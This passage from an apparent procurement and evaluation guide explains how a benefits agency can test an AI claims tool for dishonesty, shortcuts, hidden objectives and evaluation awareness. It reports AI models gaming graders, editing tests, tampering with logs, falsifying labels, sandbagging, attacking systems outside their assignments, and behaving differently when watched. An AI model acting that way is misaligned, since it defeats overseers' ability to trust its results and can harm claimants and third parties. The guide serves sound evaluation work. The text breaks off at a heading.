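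They also excluded obvious fiction and prompts that told the model outright to "lie" or "fabricate". But according to Scale Labs, 15–25% of the prompts in most categories, and about half of those on disinformation, still directly ask the model to take a position that contradicts its beliefs. A false answer to one of these may be better evidence that a model obeys bad instructions than that it deceives people on its own initiative.

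Ren and colleagues' best reply is an experiment in which they asked GPT-4o, after each response and outside its assigned role, whether what it had written was true. Its self-reports agreed with MASK's labels in 83.6% of the cases where it had clearly lied or been honest. But about two thirds of those cases were lies, so a model that always admitted to lying would have agreed about 67% of the time. The experiment is good evidence that GPT-4o could often recognise its statements as false. It does not settle whether GPT-4o meant to deceive, because a model that was only playing a role would also admit afterwards that its statements were untrue.

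xAI has changed its grading in response to this problem. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) defines lying as knowingly making false statements "intended to be received as true", and xAI used the MASK dataset to measure it. The resulting rates were 49% with thinking and 46% without, The Decoder reports, compared with 43% for Grok 4. For its newer models, xAI uses "MASK-Rectified", which does not count a response as a lie if the model is obviously role-playing and aware of it. Grok 4.5 scored 0.67% and Grok 4.6 scored 1.90%.

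The new rule is reasonable in principle, but it makes the figures hard to interpret. Both the model and the grading changed between Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.5, so either change could explain the fall from nearly half to under 2%. xAI could settle this by publishing scores for the same model under both rules. Until then, an official should not compare a rectified score with another vendor's ordinary MASK score.

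How much a high dishonesty rate matters also depends on what the model is used for. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reports that xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 with a dishonesty rate of 71.9% on MASK, a week after publishing a framework that set a limit of 50%. xAI argued that this was not a serious concern because it did not expect the coding model to be widely used as a general assistant. Even if that argument holds for programmers, it would not apply to an agency that gave the model to caseworkers.

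The claims test avoids some of these objections because its added sentence does not assign the tool a character or call for a false answer. The tool could still interpret the sentence as a request to apply stricter standards and, for example, treat an old report as missing. Testers can reduce that risk by asking only whether a particular document is in the file, which requires no judgement.

Testers could also run a second version that orders the tool to mark documents as missing. If the tool contradicts itself only when given that order, the agency mainly needs to control who can edit the instructions. If it also does so when given only the office's targets, that control will not be enough. Falsely reporting evidence as missing delays the claimant equally in both cases, so the agency should fix the problem even if people disagree about whether to call it lying.

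### Whether probes of internal activations do better

A tester could instead try to read what a model represents as true from its internal numbers, called activations. The usual tool is a probe, a small statistical classifier trained on the model's activations to separate statements already labelled true from those labelled false. The tester can then apply the probe to new answers. If the probe indicated "present" while the claims tool wrote "missing", that would be evidence of dishonesty that did not depend on the tool answering a neutral question honestly.

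Good labels for training a probe are hard to get. A probe that separates true statements from false ones may be detecting which claims are common in the model's training text rather than what the model represents as true. The tester could label answers as honest or dishonest instead, but the easiest way to get dishonest answers is to tell the model to lie, and the probe may then learn to detect that instruction. Ren and colleagues cite earlier research that probed a Llama model told to lie about true-or-false questions, a setting that Scale Labs calls artificial. To check that a probe also works on benefit claims, the agency would need cases where it already knew what the model represented as true, probably from asking it neutral questions.

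The MASK experiments offer some indirect evidence on methods that use a model's activations. Ren and colleagues compared a model's activations under honest and dishonest instructions, then trained the model to shift its activations towards the honest pattern. This raised honesty scores by 6.6 percentage points for Llama 2 7B and 13.1 for Llama 2 13B. Adding an instruction to be honest had worked better than this for the 7B model and less well for the 13B model. The experiment tested a way to change behaviour rather than detect lies, but it gives no reason to assume that access to activations makes simpler methods unnecessary.

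Probes and neutral questions have different weaknesses, so a contradiction that shows up with both is more convincing than one that shows up with either alone. An agency could use both on a model it runs on its own computers, but if it buys access over the internet, it would usually have to ask the vendor to run the probe.

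## Checking whether a good score came from a shortcut

The claims tool is right on 920 of 1,000 test files, but that score does not show how the tool reached its answers. Three kinds of shortcut could produce the same score. The vendor may have trained the model on the test files, which is called contamination. The files may contain a spurious cue, a feature that usually accompanies the right answer but isn't part of the task, like the scanner marks in the fraud detector example. Or the model may exploit the grader, meaning the program or person that marks its answers.

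A model can take any of these shortcuts and still answer consistently, so the pressure tests for dishonesty could miss them all.

### What M-25-21 advises

M-25-21's advice about vendors that train on test data calls for "assessing for overfitting to known test data". Overfitting means learning the details of particular examples instead of the general task. Vought warns that a model trained this way can learn "spurious correlations".

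This advice covers contamination and spurious cues a model picks up from test data. But a model can also learn a cue from the vendor's own training files, without seeing the test. If the agency's test files contain the same cue, the score will be too high even though the vendor did nothing wrong. The advice does not mention models that exploit a grader.

The same procurement advice encourages testing in real-world conditions, which could show whether a system depends on a cue that is missing or less reliable in daily work. Like the advice on overfitting, this recommendation is not binding.

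### Test data in the training set

A vendor that has worked for the benefits agency before may hold some of the agency's closed files. If the vendor used them for training, the model may have learned the answers. The agency can ask what data the model was trained on, but a vendor that built its tool on another company's model may not know.

A better check uses files created after the developer finished training the model. Suppose the tool is right on 92% of last year's files but only 81% of 500 files created after training ended. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The new files might be harder, for example because the agency has introduced a longer claim form, so staff should check both sets without the tool. If staff are right on 90% of each, the agency has good reason to suspect contamination, or that the tool relied on a cue that has disappeared from the newer files.

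### A cue that matches the right answer

Suppose each claim file opens with a checklist on which a clerk has ticked the documents received. The checklist matches the evidence in 920 of the 1,000 test files. A model that only copies the checklist will therefore score 92%, but the agency would be paying for information it already has in the file.

The copying model is wrong on all 80 files where the checklist and the evidence conflict. At another office, where the checklists are right only 70% of the time, it would score 70%. The table compares the copying model with one that ignores the checklist and one that relies on it for some files.

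| Model | All 1,000 files | 920 files where checklist is right | 80 files where checklist is wrong | Accuracy at the other office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the checklist | 920 right | 920 right | 0 right | 70% |
| Reads the evidence | 920 right | 846 right | 74 right | 92% |
| Does some of each | 920 right | 880 right | 40 right | 82% |

An official who saw only the overall score could not tell these models apart. Splitting the score also gives a rough estimate of how often a model copies. Suppose it copies the checklist on a share *s* of files and reads the evidence in the rest with accuracy *r*:

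> Accuracy where the checklist is right = s + (1 − s) × r
>
> Accuracy where the checklist is wrong = (1 − s) × r

The difference between the two is *s*. For the model in the last row, *s* is 95.7% minus 50%, so the model copies the checklist in about 46% of files. With only 80 conflict cases, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way.

This estimate assumes that the conflict cases are otherwise no harder than the rest. They may be harder, since a faint scan could cause both the clerk and the model to make errors. The agency can get firmer evidence by changing the checklist, and nothing else, in a copy of each file. If the tool's answer changes, the checklist caused the change. This method also lets the agency create as many conflict cases as it needs.

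Someone has to suspect the checklist before running either test. Reading the tool's mistakes can raise that suspicion, because all 80 of the copying model's errors would be in files with a wrong checklist. The examiners who settle the right answers should work from the evidence without seeing the checklist. Otherwise they may repeat the clerk's mistakes, and the test would then count the copying model's wrong answers as correct.

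### Models that exploit the grader

*Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people or machines are pushed hard to score well on it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces reward hacking to this problem.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, searched its past tests for cheating by AI models and published the results in late 2025. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a test is meant to measure and how it works in practice, in a way that makes the result invalid. It divides cheating into "solution contamination", where the model finds the answer during the test, and "grader gaming", where the model satisfies the scoring program without doing the task.

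The claims tool could take two shortcuts if the agency ran it as an agent, a model that can open files and use other software. It could look up the examiners' answers if they were in the same folder as the test files. If the grading program accepted any "present" answer with a page number, the tool could also answer "present" and cite a random page.

CAISI found these rates of successful cheating in its records:

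| Test | What the models did | Share of test records |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks so that the code would pass | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version (security flaws) | Crashed the target server instead of using the specified flaw | 4.8% |

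These figures are lower bounds, because the search may have missed some cases. Attempts were much more common than successes. For example, CAISI found that all 14 models tested on Cybench tried to guess the answer to at least one puzzle, but none of the guesses was right. The rates are therefore low partly because the tests were hard to cheat on.

A shortcut can have a larger effect elsewhere. CAISI's *Background* cites work by Scale AI, which found models searching for benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, a site that hosts many AI models and benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%.

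CAISI's definition of cheating does not depend on whether the model broke an explicit rule or should have known better, so a finding of cheating is not by itself evidence that the model was dishonest. The definition makes sense for an agency that wants to know whether a score is valid.

Newer models still try to cheat. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which reports that every model it examined tried to cheat on security tasks. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, there were five models, and GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of its runs. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and it suggests that training methods have a large influence. An agency should therefore not assume that a more advanced model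 will cheat more or less than an older one.

### Tasks with no legitimate solution

On an ordinary task, a tester has to work out whether the model earned its score. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoid this problem in *ImpossibleBench* by using coding tasks that a model cannot pass honestly. They took problems from the existing benchmarks LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench and changed the automatic tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, a function that should return 2 might have to return 3 to pass. They told the models to follow the written instructions and to stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any pass counted as cheating.

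The benchmark has two versions of each task. The "one-off" version changes one expected result, while the "conflicting" version adds a test that contradicts an existing one. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off tasks from SWE-bench and 54% of the conflicting ones. It cheated on 2.9% of the one-off tasks from LiveCodeBench, which are shorter and need only one file. Some models edited the tests despite an explicit ban. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test and gave it the expected answer.

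ImpossibleBench is better evidence of what a model tends to do when it cannot succeed honestly than of how often it cheats on ordinary tasks. GPT-5's rate doesn't mean that three quarters of its ordinary scores are false, because ordinary tasks have a legitimate solution. CAISI found successful cheating in well under 1% of its records for SWE-bench Verified, the source of ImpossibleBench's longer tasks. Zhong and colleagues also let the models edit the tests, whereas the usual scoring system restores the original tests before grading.

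Small changes to the setup had large effects on cheating. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, they cut it only from 66% to 54%. Letting GPT-5 flag a faulty SWE-bench task and stop reduced its rate from 54% to 9%, but the same option did much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to nearly zero but also hurt performance on the ordinary tasks.

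The benefits agency can build a similar test. Suppose the tool must enter the date of the specialist's report, and the agency's software accepts a record only if the date field is filled in. The written instructions tell the tool to refer the file to a caseworker if it can't read the date. Testers remove the date everywhere it appears in 100 files, then run the files through the tool. Any record that the software accepts must contain an invented date.

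If the tool invents dates in 30 of the 100 files, and 1% of the agency's 50,000 yearly claims have unreadable dates, the agency could expect about 150 invented dates a year. It should then give the tool a "date unreadable" option that the software accepts, and repeat the test.

### One model with three very different scores

Testers also have to decide how to score the cheating they find. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, showed how much this can matter when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

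METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep working (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). METR uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

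GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR (2026) had evaluated with the same standard agent software. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated three results:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
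| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given; beyond the reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

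The benefits agency could face the same choice on a smaller scale. Suppose the claims tool got 60 of its 920 right answers by opening the examiners' answer sheet. Its accuracy is 92% if those answers count as successes and 86% if they count as failures. Discarding the 60 files gives 860 out of 940, or 91.5%, but that figure is too high if the tool cheated mainly on the hard files. METR had a similar problem, because discarding cheating attempts left it with no data for several of its longest and most informative tasks.

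An agency should ask vendors how many successes involved a shortcut and how they scored those successes. In *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, Buntz (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges in its system card that the model sometimes cheated on tasks.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. The agents were supposed to work separately but coordinated over several days through a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a six-day investigation at OpenAI by two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

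METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the investigation that the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours, then worked for days to make the scorer accept it.

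The incident shows that attempts to exploit a grader can cause harm outside the test. It is less relevant to a claims tool that can only read a file and return an answer, because such a tool cannot attack another system. The risk is greater for an agent with internet access and permission to run its own code.

GPT-5.6 models became available for government work a few weeks later. Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* on 4 August that agencies could use them through ChatGPT Enterprise, which is authorised under FedRAMP, the federal security programme for cloud services. She noted that one of the models had been involved in the attack. FedRAMP authorisation covers the security of the cloud service and does not measure how often a model takes shortcuts, so an agency still has to test for them in its own use.

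### Whether reward hacking spreads to other misconduct

Cheating on coding tasks may matter even to an agency that never gives a model such tasks, because a model rewarded for cheating in training may start to misbehave in other ways.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tested this with Llama 3.3 70B, Meta's language model. The researchers trained it on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and rewarded it for passing those tests. Its instructions included hints about how to cheat. They then measured its behaviour in unrelated scenarios. In one, it could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system to monitor it. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules.

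Misconduct in these scenarios rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in training runs where the model never learned to cheat. Telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable kept its misconduct close to the level in those runs. Jose and Stastny acknowledge that another research group found no measurable benefit from this remedy.

The researchers also trained the model beforehand on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, to try to change its attitude. Its answers then described reward hacking favourably, even when challenged. But once it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models that had not seen the documents, with misconduct scores of 0.37 to 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36. An agency should therefore not rely on a model's answers about cheating to predict how it will behave.

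The study is good evidence that learned cheating can spread to other misconduct, but it is less useful for estimating how often this happens in commercial models. It used one model and one small set of problems, and the models that learned to cheat did so almost every time. The misconduct occurred in simulated scenarios graded by another AI model. If a vendor reports that its model cheats on coding tests, the benefits agency has a reason to test the claims tool for dishonesty, but it does not yet have evidence that the tool will mislead claimants.

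### Reviewing transcripts

A transcript records what a model wrote and did during a test, including any files it opened. Reading transcripts is the most direct way to check whether the claims tool looked at the answer sheet. But reading 1,000 of them would take people a long time, and a small sample could miss rare cheating.

CAISI first has other language models search for cheating. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains that each reviewer model receives a list of known types of cheating, with examples of what to flag and what to ignore. People then check the apparent successes. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends telling the reviewer models the intended solution and combining the verdicts of several. For the claims tool, that means giving the reviewer the page number of the specialist's report, so it can flag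 any "present" answer the tool gave without opening that page.

Automatic review still misses a lot of cheating. Zhong and colleagues tested two reviewer models, which caught 86–89% of it on the simpler coding tasks but only 42–65% on the complex ones. In one missed case, the model had described its workaround as a way to support older software, and the reviewer accepted that explanation.

Asking the tested model is even less reliable. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to cheating and called it wrong less than half the time. The cheating often didn't appear in their written reasoning either. OpenAI's results with confessions are consistent with this because they came from a model with special training.

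The agency can also make cheating harder before the test begins. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline and suggests adding checks hidden from the model. It also recommends stating clear rules in the instructions and automatically failing any run that breaks them. The benefits agency could turn off internet access, store the examiners' answers on a separate system, and instruct the tool to use only the medical documents.

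Finally, the agency should keep its test records where the tool cannot change them. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents tried to tamper with logs, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts investigators examined were spoofed.

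## Looking for hidden objectives and behaviour that changes under test

Suppose the benefits agency has ruled out shortcuts, so the claims tool's 92% score reflects how well it reads the 1,000 test files. The tool may still have a hidden objective that those files don't bring out, or behave differently when nobody is testing it.

### Why ordinary test cases miss a hidden objective

Suppose the tool learned in training to favour a large chain of clinics. When one of these clinics has not sent a required report, the tool often answers "present", so the clinic is not asked for it. The tool does the task normally on every other file.

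If all 1,000 test files contain a report from the chain, the tool scores the same as an unbiased one. If ten files lack one and the tool wrongly answers "present" for five of them, its accuracy falls by half a percentage point, well within the margin of error.

The argument can be put formally. A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each answer *a* to each input *x*. Let T be the set of inputs in the test, and suppose two policies agree on all of them:

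> π₁(a | x) = π₂(a | x) for every x in T and every answer a

The score depends only on the inputs in T and the answers to them. Both policies give those answers with the same probabilities, so their scores have the same distribution, and no pass mark can distinguish the policies. The policies can still differ in any way on inputs outside T.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, makes this argument for whole conversations, in which the tester's next message may depend on the model's last reply. The reasoning carries over because the probability of a transcript is a product of the choices made at each turn:

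> P(transcript) = Πₜ q(oₜ | hₜ₋₁) × π(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Here hₜ₋₁ is the conversation so far, q is the tester's rule for choosing the next message oₜ, and π is the model's policy for its reply aₜ. If two policies give the same reply probabilities at every point the test can reach, each transcript has the same probability under both.

Santos-Grueiro also allows for the model's reply to depend on any signal that correlates with being tested, such as an oddly tidy file. A model could then follow one rule in tests and another in ordinary use, even on files that look alike to the tester. For example, he trained a small Llama model that complied perfectly when the conversation was plainly an evaluation and diverged when the cues were only implicit.

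Tests can still find violations and measure how often they occur, so he does not conclude that testing is useless. If the agency draws 1,000 files at random from real claims and finds no favouritism, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.3%. At 50,000 claims a year, that could still mean up to about 150 affected claims. The calculation assumes that the tool treats test files and live files alike.

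### Searching for planted objectives

In an alignment audit, investigators look for hidden or unintended behaviour in a model. Nobody has a list of commercial models with hidden objectives, so researchers test audit methods on models in which they have planted one. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an early exercise in which Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a model a reward-hacking objective and trained it to conceal that objective. Four human teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective.

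Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor and built 56 models for it to investigate. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained the models not to admit the behaviour when asked.

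The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and, in most trials, use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any was right. The table gives the success rate for some of the tools across all the models.

| What the auditor could use | Access it needs | Successful audits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat, including control of the instructions | Queries | 35.5% |
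| Chat, plus transcripts from the automated auditing program Petri | Queries | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus many replies whose opening words the auditor's tool supplied | Queries, with control over how a reply begins | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus many messages that the model wrote in the user's place | Queries outside the normal chat format | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many continuations of raw text | Queries outside the normal chat format | 58.0% |
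| Chat, plus replies after shifting the model's activations towards honesty | Model internals | 22.3% |

The three best methods need no access to the model's internals, but they need more control than a vendor's chat window usually gives. For an agency limited to ordinary chat, the relevant figure is 35.5%. Even that overstates what the agency could expect, because the auditor had ten guesses and knew there was something to find.

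One planted behaviour closely resembles the bias towards the clinic chain. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, and behaved normally with everyone else. The auditor rarely found this by chatting with the model, and none of the tools that used the model's internals helped. When the auditor could see messages the model wrote in the user's place, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

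Access to internals helped in some other cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever specific legislation came up. The auditor found this in one of 16 attempts by chatting with the model, and in eight of 16 with a tool that breaks activations down into recognisable topics. But on the models with the more effective training against confession, tools that used internals reduced the auditor's success rate by almost four percentage points on average. The auditor sometimes followed false leads or drew the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. An agency that negotiates access to a model's internals will therefore also need people who can interpret them.

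Hidden objectives are much easier to find when auditors know what to suspect. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that auditors using queries detected nothing when they did not know whom the model favoured, even if they knew when it would act on that loyalty.

### The risk of false alarms

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark cannot measure how often an auditor would accuse a clean model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included clean models. One team trained five models, two of which sandbagged (concealed an ability during a test), and another team had to work out which ones did.

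The second team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and probing activations. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagging all three clean models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, while coin tosses would average 2.5.

Training on a single correct example of the task was enough to restore the full performance of both sandbagging models. Training was less reliable for detecting sandbagging, because it sometimes improved the clean models too.

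Taylor and colleagues caution that one team and so few models cannot give a dependable detection rate. Still, an agency should treat an auditor's claim that a model is hiding something with some of the same caution as a clean report, and ask how often the auditor's method flags models that are hiding nothing.

### Tests for covert action

A tester can also look directly for covert behaviour instead of searching for a hidden goal. Apollo Research tests AI models for deception by putting them in a simulated job and checking whether they strategically misrepresent, omit or conceal information that users or developers would consider important. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports Apollo's results for Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

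In one scenario, the model had to label data for research on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo then ran the scenario 20,000 times with instructions that explained how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare, and Astra falsified no labels. At the original rate, it would have falsified labels in about 34 of those runs, so the explanation probably reduced falsification. When Apollo asked follow-up questions about the falsified work, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld a correction.

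The fall from 36% to 0.17% may overstate the progress, because Astra's written reasoning contained references to being evaluated in 41.1% of samples across Apollo's scenarios, and in 50.6% when it was set to reason for longest. Apollo also had only three days for its tests. Apollo believes that, under these conditions, low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

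### How often models recognise a test

Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested *evaluation awareness*. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it by showing 12 models 413 test transcripts and 333 transcripts of real use, and asking which were which. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. In each commercial family, the newest model scored highest.

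These scores show that a model can tell tests from real use when asked, but not that it considers the question while working. Testers often look for evidence of that in the model's written reasoning, but Li and colleagues treat such mentions as a lower bound, because a model may recognise a test without writing it down. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 likewise describes the model's evaluation awareness as significant and "not always verbalized". Its card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that awareness expressed in writing was "significantly higher than in prior models".

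The rate of evaluation awareness depends heavily on how realistic the test is. Using simulated software responses, OpenAI had Astra redo the last step of 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to several earlier models. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these tasks, far less than in Apollo's scenarios. The figure was 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% for the earlier models' original work.

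*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that Anthropic uses a different measure for its Claude models. An investigator examines the model's internals during simulated conversations, and a second AI model scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal signs of recognising a test are connected to a concrete choice the model made. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of conversations, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures are not comparable with OpenAI's, which are based only on what a model writes.

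### How recognition changes behaviour

cheema's main complaint is that the Mythos 5.2 system card does not report whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Other evidence points in both directions.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, placed Claude Fable 5.2 in a task with a tempting shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When the instructions began with a sentence explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate dropped to 7%. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

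Fadelli reports in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* that researchers in India found a similar effect in ten mostly older models. The models followed a rule more often when told that someone might monitor their answers, by an average of 5 to 50 percentage points depending on the model. A developer can also suppress a model's internal sign that it is being tested. Ivanov, writing on an online forum, quotes an Anthropic system card in which doing this moderately increased misaligned behaviour.

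In a November 2026 study described in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in comparable situations from real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. This contrasts with the evidence above, which suggests that tests make models look better than they are.

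This may be because the models misjudged what the test was for. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when their reasoning correctly identified the purpose as respecting warnings. They succeeded in only 22.8% when they thought the purpose was to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material, perhaps because they treated the genuine warning as an attack. Hsu and Arnesen acknowledge that they could match tests to real cases only approximately and that six models is a small sample.

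An agency therefore can't correct a test score for evaluation awareness by subtracting a fixed amount. The claims tool might process files more carefully if it detects that its work is being checked, or it might treat an artificial-looking file as a fraud test and mark genuine documents as missing.

### What an agency can check with queries alone

The agency's best protection is to check work the tool has already done. If an examiner picks live files at random after the tool has answered, nothing in those files can signal that they will be checked. The monthly recheck of 200 files described earlier works this way. If the tool scored 92% in the formal test but 87% on the 2,400 live files rechecked over a year, and staff did equally well on both sets, the agency should investigate whether the tool behaves differently in tests.

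A recheck finds problems only after they have affected claimants, so the agency should also look for them before deployment. It could run the same 500 files twice, once with the normal instructions and once with an added sentence saying the run is a test, as peralice did. It should also try an irrelevant sentence for comparison, as in the pressure test described earlier. If the test sentence changes 45 answers and the irrelevant one changes 12, the tool behaves differently when told it is being tested. Finding no difference is less informative, because the tool may have recognised both runs as tests.

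The agency could also measure how realistic its test files look. The method Li and colleagues used needs only queries, so testers could show the model a mix of test and live files and ask it to sort them. An AUROC near 0.5 would be reassuring, if the model answers honestly. If it is closer to 0.9, the testers should find out how the model recognises the test files.

To look for favouritism, testers can remove the specialist's report from 200 files and make two copies of each, one with the clinic chain's name on the remaining pages and one with the name of an unrelated clinic. If the tool wrongly answers "present" for 36 of the copies with the chain's name and 12 of the others, the name is affecting its answers. This is strong evidence, but only about the chain, so the agency would have to repeat the test for anyone else who could gain from a biased answer, such as the vendor's other customers.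 It could still miss a bias that nobody thought of.

### What requires internals or training data

If the claims tool favours a clinic chain because of its training records, reading those records may be the quickest way to find out, but usually only the developer can do this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes a review of training data, automated audits, analyses of the model's internals and monitoring of its use within the company.

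The monitoring found Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it covered. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to complete the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic still raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

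Santos-Grueiro argues that testers need evidence beyond inputs and outputs to tell apart models that behave identically in a test. The mixed results in AuditBench show that having such evidence doesn't guarantee success. An agency that runs an openly available model itself can probe it, retrain it or suppress signs of evaluation awareness, but it will rarely have the training data. Other agencies depend on the vendor or an outside auditor for this work.

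### Whether planted objectives say anything about real models

Researchers plant an objective through brief extra training, which may produce a model quite unlike one that acquired a goal by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that their models may be easier to audit for this reason. Taylor and colleagues suggest that theirs may be harder to audit, because a team deliberately trained them to fool evaluators. Nobody can therefore tell whether audits of commercial models would succeed more or less often than the published rates.

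Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, show that how researchers plant a hidden rule in a model can affect audit results. They examined 80 published models that each hid a rule for a decision such as whether to buy a car. These models kept only about 86% of the original model's chat quality and 47% of its score for how natural their reasoning looked. When Wang and colleagues planted the same rules by training on pairs of better and worse answers, the models stayed closer to the original. The more a model's general abilities recovered, the better one tool for reading activations tended to reveal its rule. An audit method that fails on a damaged model might therefore do better on an intact one.

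They suggest blending the altered model with the original:

> W = (1 − q) × W₀ + q × W₁

Here W₀ and W₁ are the model's internal settings before and after the behaviour is planted, and q is a number from 0 to 1. A lower q gives a more natural model with a weaker planted behaviour. They also planted more realistic faults that a medical model might pick up from ordinary training, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients.

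The best argument for testing audits on planted objectives is that researchers know the right answer, so they can count what an audit misses. If auditors often miss an objective they know exists, a clean report on a commercial model deserves little confidence. Finding a planted objective tells researchers less, because the same method might not find one that arose naturally.

### Whether staged scenarios say anything about real use

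Contrived scenarios face a similar objection, which the OpenAI study partly supports, because all six models behaved better in real work than in the test. One response is to base scenarios on real events. According to OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute did this for Astra after other models had attacked real open-source software projects. It gave Astra difficult security puzzles in a simulation where internet access appeared to have been left on by mistake. Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in two of 500.

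Astra's reasoning often raised the possibility that the environment was simulated, which it was. The institute acknowledges that the result is much weaker evidence about real use if Astra attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their assignments. A vendor therefore can't dismiss a bad result just because the model recognised the test.

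The two rates also show how much a clearer instruction can help, and an agency can use that finding without deciding how realistic the scenario was. But it needs its own live files to find the rate for benefit claims.

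## Getting evidence from vendors and government testers

If the claims tool has a hidden objective, the evidence may be in training records or internal signals that only the vendor can examine. The benefits agency is most likely to get that evidence before it signs a contract, while the vendor still wants the sale. OMB memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (April 2025), covers this stage for AI in general, and M-26-04 (December 2025) covers it for language models.

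### What M-26-04 requires

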